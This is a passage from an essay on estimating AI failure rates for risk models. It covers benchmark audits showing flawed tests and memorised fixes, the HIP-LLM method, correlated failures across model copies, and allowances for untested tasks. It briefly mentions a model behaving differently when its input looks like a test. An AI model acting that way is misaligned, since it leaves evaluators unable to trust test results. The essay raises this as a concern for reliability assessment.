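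SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, shows that even this is difficult. Each of its 500 problems asks a model to fix a real fault in open-source software, and hidden tests check whether the fix is correct. Three engineers had reviewed each problem before it entered the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of them (59.4 percent).

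In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name not in the description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are about 16 percent of the 500. That is still a lot compared with the failure rate of the best models, which solved 80.9 percent and so failed about 95 problems. If one of these models failed all 82 flawed problems only because of the flaws, it failed about 13 of the other 418, a failure rate of 3 percent instead of 19.

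The true correction is probably smaller, since models passed some of the flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning drew on memorized release notes that mentioned the exact parameter the hidden tests required. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or specific details for at least some problems, presumably because these were in their training data. The score therefore reflects both correct fixes that the tests rejected and successes that came partly from memory.

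OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some of the tests accept incomplete fixes. The best pass rate had reached 80.3 percent, but only roughly 70 percent of the tasks were sound, so models must have passed some of the broken ones.

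In the second audit, a review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the categories the agents had flagged in 74 percent of cases. Hollnagel and Amalberti's air traffic observers agreed on far fewer errors, but the two measures differ. The engineers could also consult the agents' analysis after forming a first opinion.

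Grading mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose a model truly fails 1 percent of its tasks, and the tests catch every failure but wrongly reject 2 percent of correct answers. The measured failure rate is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.03

which is three times the true rate. For a model that fails half its tasks, the same mistake would raise the measured rate only from 50 to 51 percent.

The objection that errors cannot be counted is therefore weaker for AI programming than for a controller's decisions, but the choice of criterion still matters, as it did at Davis-Besse. Unlike accident investigators, researchers who keep a model's answers can correct a faulty test and grade the same answers again. This does not help much when the graders disagree about what a good answer is, as they may with legal advice or a drafted email. For such tasks, researchers need to report a measure of the graders'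 agreement alongside the failure rate.

### What a nominal rate for a model would mean

A nominal rate can mean an intrinsic tendency to fail, the rate in stated reference conditions, or an average over the conditions that occur. A fixed model comes closer to having an intrinsic tendency than a person does. Once training ends, the model's numerical weights determine how probable each answer is for a given input and settings, apart from small rounding differences. But each input has its own probabilities, and no model answers without an input, so Hollnagel's objection to an intrinsic rate applies to models as well as people.

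A benchmark score is a rate in reference conditions if the testers describe the tasks, instructions, tools and scoring. *Probability Priors* gives its 10 percent figure without such a description. The figure cannot be an average for a particular use either, because the page does not specify a mix of tasks, so an analyst could not tell what observation would prove it wrong.

An average over real use requires an operational profile. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) had already included the operating environment in its definition of AI reliability, along with failure and time. HIP-LLM, a method for language models, includes the profile in its calculation.

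### HIP-LLM step by step

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without a failure, when the tasks come independently from a stated profile π:

R(n, π) = P(all n tasks succeed)

The ordinary failure probability is 1 − R(1, π). If the model succeeds on each task with a known probability θ, R(n, π) is θⁿ. A model that succeeds 87 percent of the time has about a 25 percent chance of completing ten tasks in a row.

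The method estimates θ in stages:

1. The analyst divides the tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains.
2. The model attempts tasks from each subdomain, with a new session for every task, and the analyst counts the successes.
3. The analyst estimates a success rate for each subdomain, using results from the rest of its domain to steady the estimate.
4. The analyst averages these rates, weighting each by its share of real use.
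5. The analyst repeats the calculation with a range of prior assumptions and reports the lowest and highest results.

Stage 3 matters most when a subdomain has little data. If the model succeeds on C of N tasks, the domain's average success rate is μ, and ν expresses how similar the analyst expects the subdomains to be, then the estimate is

(C + μν) ÷ (N + ν)

Suppose μ is 0.8 and ν is 20. Two successes in 5 tasks would give an estimate of 0.72 instead of 0.4, because 5 tasks are weak evidence that this subdomain is unusual. With 200 successes in 500 tasks, it would be about 0.42. In practice, the analyst does not know μ and ν, so HIP-LLM averages over plausible values of both.

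The method does not share evidence between domains. This is questionable when the same model works in every domain, since a weakness such as a tendency to ignore part of an instruction could harm both its programs and its legal summaries. Analysts who expect such a shared weakness can put the two kinds of task in the same domain.

The range of priors in stage 5 shows how much a result depends on assumptions made before the test. The paper explains this with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses. A standard prior has the same effect as adding some earlier tosses to the data. If the analyst allows 1 to 3 earlier heads and 1 to 3 earlier tails, the estimated probability of heads runs from 4/14 to 6/14, or 0.29 to 0.43. (The paper prints a range of 0.31 to 0.38, which is too narrow for these priors.) With thousands of tosses, the range would almost disappear.

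Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on public sets of coding and reading questions. GPT-4o answered 90.9 percent correctly in a set of yes-or-no questions but only 55.2 percent in a set of high school reading questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 and 84 percent. They then changed the mix of the two sets. Applying the mixes to the raw scores gives these failure rates:

| Share of high school questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
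|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 11% |
| 52% | 28% | 13% |
| 90% | 41% | 15% |

GPT-4o's failure rate triples although the model is the same. A company that asks mostly yes-or-no questions could reasonably consider GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 similar, while a school should clearly prefer Sonnet 4.5. A single nominal rate for language models would mislead at least one of these users.

The evidence that HIP-LLM is more accurate than simpler methods is weak. In a simulation with a true success rate of 0.586 and 1,900 tasks, its central estimates ranged from 0.574 to 0.582 when it had the correct profile, and three other methods produced similar estimates. With ten times as many tasks, some of the printed results cannot be right, because in two of three cases all the central estimates lie below the 90 percent interval reported beside them. The method is more useful for making the profile and the assumptions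 explicit.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage data, so the profile in these experiments was also a substitute. They mostly weighted the subdomains by the number of questions in each test set. For real deployments, they recommend sorting logged requests into categories and updating the weights as use changes. They also assume perfect scoring, which the two benchmark audits show is a strong assumption even for code. HIP-LLM does not cover agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools, unless the analyst treats a whole run as one task.

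### Experiments that change one condition

Ratings of performance factors could not separate understaffing from time pressure at the invented plant. AI researchers can usually avoid this problem by choosing the conditions themselves. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the same task to single agents and teams, and AISI varied twelve circumstances at random.

Such experiments measure the effect of a change but often don't show why it occurs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a set of 257 short programming tasks. It solved 47.1 percent when only the first attempt counted and 49.4 percent when success on any of three attempts counted. If each attempt had an independent 47.1 percent chance of success, three attempts would have solved about 85 percent (1 − 0.529³ ≈ 0.85). The extra attempts solved only about 6 of the 136 tasks that had failed on the first.

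The model may have misinterpreted the same tasks every time, or faulty tests may have rejected correct programs every time, as in SWE-bench Verified. Both explanations fit the numbers, but the first calls for a better model and the second for better tests. Someone would have to read the failed programs to tell which is right.

In their memory experiment, they put 300 reading questions into one continuous conversation and recorded how much text the model retained. They calculated how overall reliability would change if the success rate on these questions rose from 0.915 to 0.940 or 0.945. A change in the average does not capture the most worrying effect of memory, which is that one mistake can lead to several more.

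Changing one condition at a time also misses interactions, like the one between hurry and unclear labels. Researchers can look for these by testing combinations. Twelve conditions that are each present or absent make 4,096 combinations, and running each one 100 times would take about 410,000 runs. AISI ran more than 600,000, though it spread them over 23 models. No simulator study could put human crews through anywhere near that many runs. So the objection to factor lists is much weaker for AI, if researchers do the experiments instead of borrowing ratings from elsewhere.

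Analysts still have to think of the conditions to vary, and HRA's existing lists of factors may not help. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) discusses people who work alongside AI. It points out that an analyst could put the AI under existing factors such as the interface, complexity or training, but nobody set the values of those factors with AI in mind. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes would prefer new task types and new factors. They also warn that people may come to rely on the AI too much and lose the skill to intervene. An AI component can therefore change the human error probabilities in a risk model as well as add its own failure rate.

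### Copies, resets and updates

The simulator study at Halden could include only 14 crews, and a crew that has met a false gauge once will remember it. A tester can give a fixed model the same false gauge 3,000 times and reset it after each run. If the model never fails, the result supports an upper limit of about 0.001 on its failure rate in that context. But the runs have to vary as real cases do, because repeating one identical input shows little beyond how the model handles that input.

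Evidence about an AI component's failure rate can become outdated overnight, because a developer can replace a model everywhere at once, whereas a crew changes gradually as people retire and others complete their training. Mishra and colleagues note that each new version can bring new weaknesses and needs recalibration, and Skogstad and colleagues make a similar point about systems that keep learning. Repeating 3,000 automatically graded tests may take little effort, but if an expert has to spend ten minutes on each answer, grading them takes 500 hours for every update.

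Copies of a model also tend to have the same weaknesses. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term "monoculture collapse" for failures in which agents built on similar models go wrong on the same inputs. They add that agents may reinforce each other's errors instead of checking independently, and conclude that a collection of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe.

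Dependence between failures is most serious when one component is supposed to catch what another has missed. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a researcher who identifies 80 percent of hazards and an AI assistant that identifies 70 percent. If their misses are independent, both will miss 6 percent of hazards (0.2 × 0.3). If the assistant misses everything the researcher misses, both will miss 20 percent. Two copies of the assistant would both miss 9 percent if their misses were independent, but 30 percent if they always missed the same hazards. Sonnet 4.5's three attempts at each programming task were much closer to this second case.

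Shared weaknesses can also make a system more reliable when it needs every part to work. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) uses illustrative figures for a caregiver robot whose three layers work with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. If the layers fail independently, all three work with probability 0.787. The example assumes instead that each pair fails together 2 percent of the time and all three fail together 0.4 percent of the time, partly because the layers share a language model. The probability that at least one fails is then

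0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 − 3 × 0.02 + 0.004 = 0.174

so all three work with probability 0.826. The failures coincide more often, which leaves more occasions with no failure at all. But if any one layer were enough to keep the patient safe, the same dependence would make a total failure ten times as likely, raising it from 0.0004 to 0.004. An analyst who knows nothing about the dependence can be sure only that all three layers work at least 77 percent of the time.

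Dependence also matters across organisations. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same model, and on any day it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each. If the failures are independent, the model will fail at about one hospital each day. If they all come from the same weakness, it will fail at no hospital on most days, but at all 1,000 together about once every three years. The failure rate for each hospital is the same in both cases, so a risk model for one hospital would not show the difference.

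### The tasks nobody tested

A test result covers only the kinds of task the testers included. Suppose they have established an upper limit of 0.001 for the tasks that make up 98 percent of real use, and know nothing about the remaining 2 percent. The model might fail on all of those, so the limit for real use is

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.021

This is a worst case rather than a prediction, since a model will seldom fail on every unfamiliar task. But it is the lowest limit the evidence supports, and it is 21 times as high as the one from the test. The untested tasks account for about 95 percent of it, so more testing of the familiar ones hardly helps:

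| What the analyst knows | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| At most 0.001 on 98% of tasks, nothing about the rest | 0.021 |
| At most 0.0001 on 98% of tasks, nothing about the rest | 0.020 |
| At most 0.001 on 98% of tasks, at most 0.1 on the rest | 0.003 |
| At most 0.001 on 99.9% of tasks, nothing about the rest | 0.002 |

The second row would take about 30,000 failure-free trials instead of 3,000, for almost no benefit. The third row needs only about 30 failure-free trials on the unfamiliar tasks, if the testers can identify those tasks and sample them fairly.

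Analysts also have to estimate the 98 percent. If they check 1,000 logged tasks and find that 20 are of a kind nobody tested, the true share of such tasks could plausibly be as high as 2.9 percent, which raises the limit to about 0.03. A task counts as tested only if the model handles it the same way in testing and in use, which is doubtful for a model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

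A plant could also send unfamiliar tasks to a person. If a filter recognised nine in ten of them, the model would handle unfamiliar tasks on 0.2 percent of occasions, and its contribution to the limit would fall to about 0.003. The risk model would then have to include the probability that the person fails at the tasks the filter sends to them, which may be the hardest ones.

HIP-LLM as tested makes no allowance for untested tasks, because its weights for the tested subdomains add up to 1. An analyst could add a domain for everything untested, give it a weight of 2 percent, and let its priors extend to certain failure. The upper result would then show how much of the uncertainty comes from untested tasks.

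### Three ways to treat AI in a risk model

Some analysts would leave out failure rates. Their case is strongest for an agent that can choose its own actions in an open environment, where nobody can list the failures in advance or say which tasks it will meet. People who rely on a risk model may also remember a failure rate but forget the conditions attached to it. Engineers can reduce some risks without an estimate. An engineer who removes an agent's permission to delete records does not need to know how often it would have deleted the wrong ones. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a framework in which assessors trace how a hazard could lead to harm, then assign a band of risk and document their assumptions. A band implies less precision than a point estimate, but an analyst who wants to combine "medium" with the probability that a pump fails must convert the band into numbers.

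Others would keep nominal rates and multipliers like those in *Probability Priors*. Their best argument is that people have to make decisions before they have data. An organisation with forty new AI components and enough money to test five has to choose which five, and a rough ranking may be enough for that. A written prior can also be corrected as data comes in. The *Probability Priors* prior for a language model's accidents is equivalent to 8 failures in 88 earlier tasks. After 1,000 real tasks with 20 failures, the estimate falls to about 2.6 percent, and the original guess has little effect. If the multipliers were applied to odds, as AISI's are, the agent with a supposed 400 percent chance of failure would get 83 percent instead.

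But better arithmetic does not make the multipliers correct, and the experiment with teams of agents showed that a multiplier measured on one model may be badly wrong for another. This approach is defensible for choosing what to test, but it is a weak basis for deciding that a component is safe enough to use.

The remaining option is to report conditional rates with a stated profile and an allowance for untested contexts. This gives each failure rate a context, which Hollnagel's critics and defenders can agree it needs, and lets other people check the numbers. The analyst can change the weights when the mix of tasks changes, without repeating every test, and can tell which results no longer apply when the model changes. Staged testing, as Reid and colleagues recommend, starts with simulations and gradually increases exposure to real harm, which can reveal untested tasks before the component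 can do much damage.

The practical objection is that the allowance may be so large that the result is of little use. If 2 percent of a component's tasks are unfamiliar, the guaranteed limit on its failure rate cannot fall below 0.02, however well it performs on the others. A regulator who requires 0.001 would have to refuse the component, restrict it to familiar tasks, or accept someone's judgement about the unfamiliar ones. That judgement could be as uncertain as any in HRA, but it would apply to a stated 2 percent of the work, and the regulator could ask for tests of those tasks.
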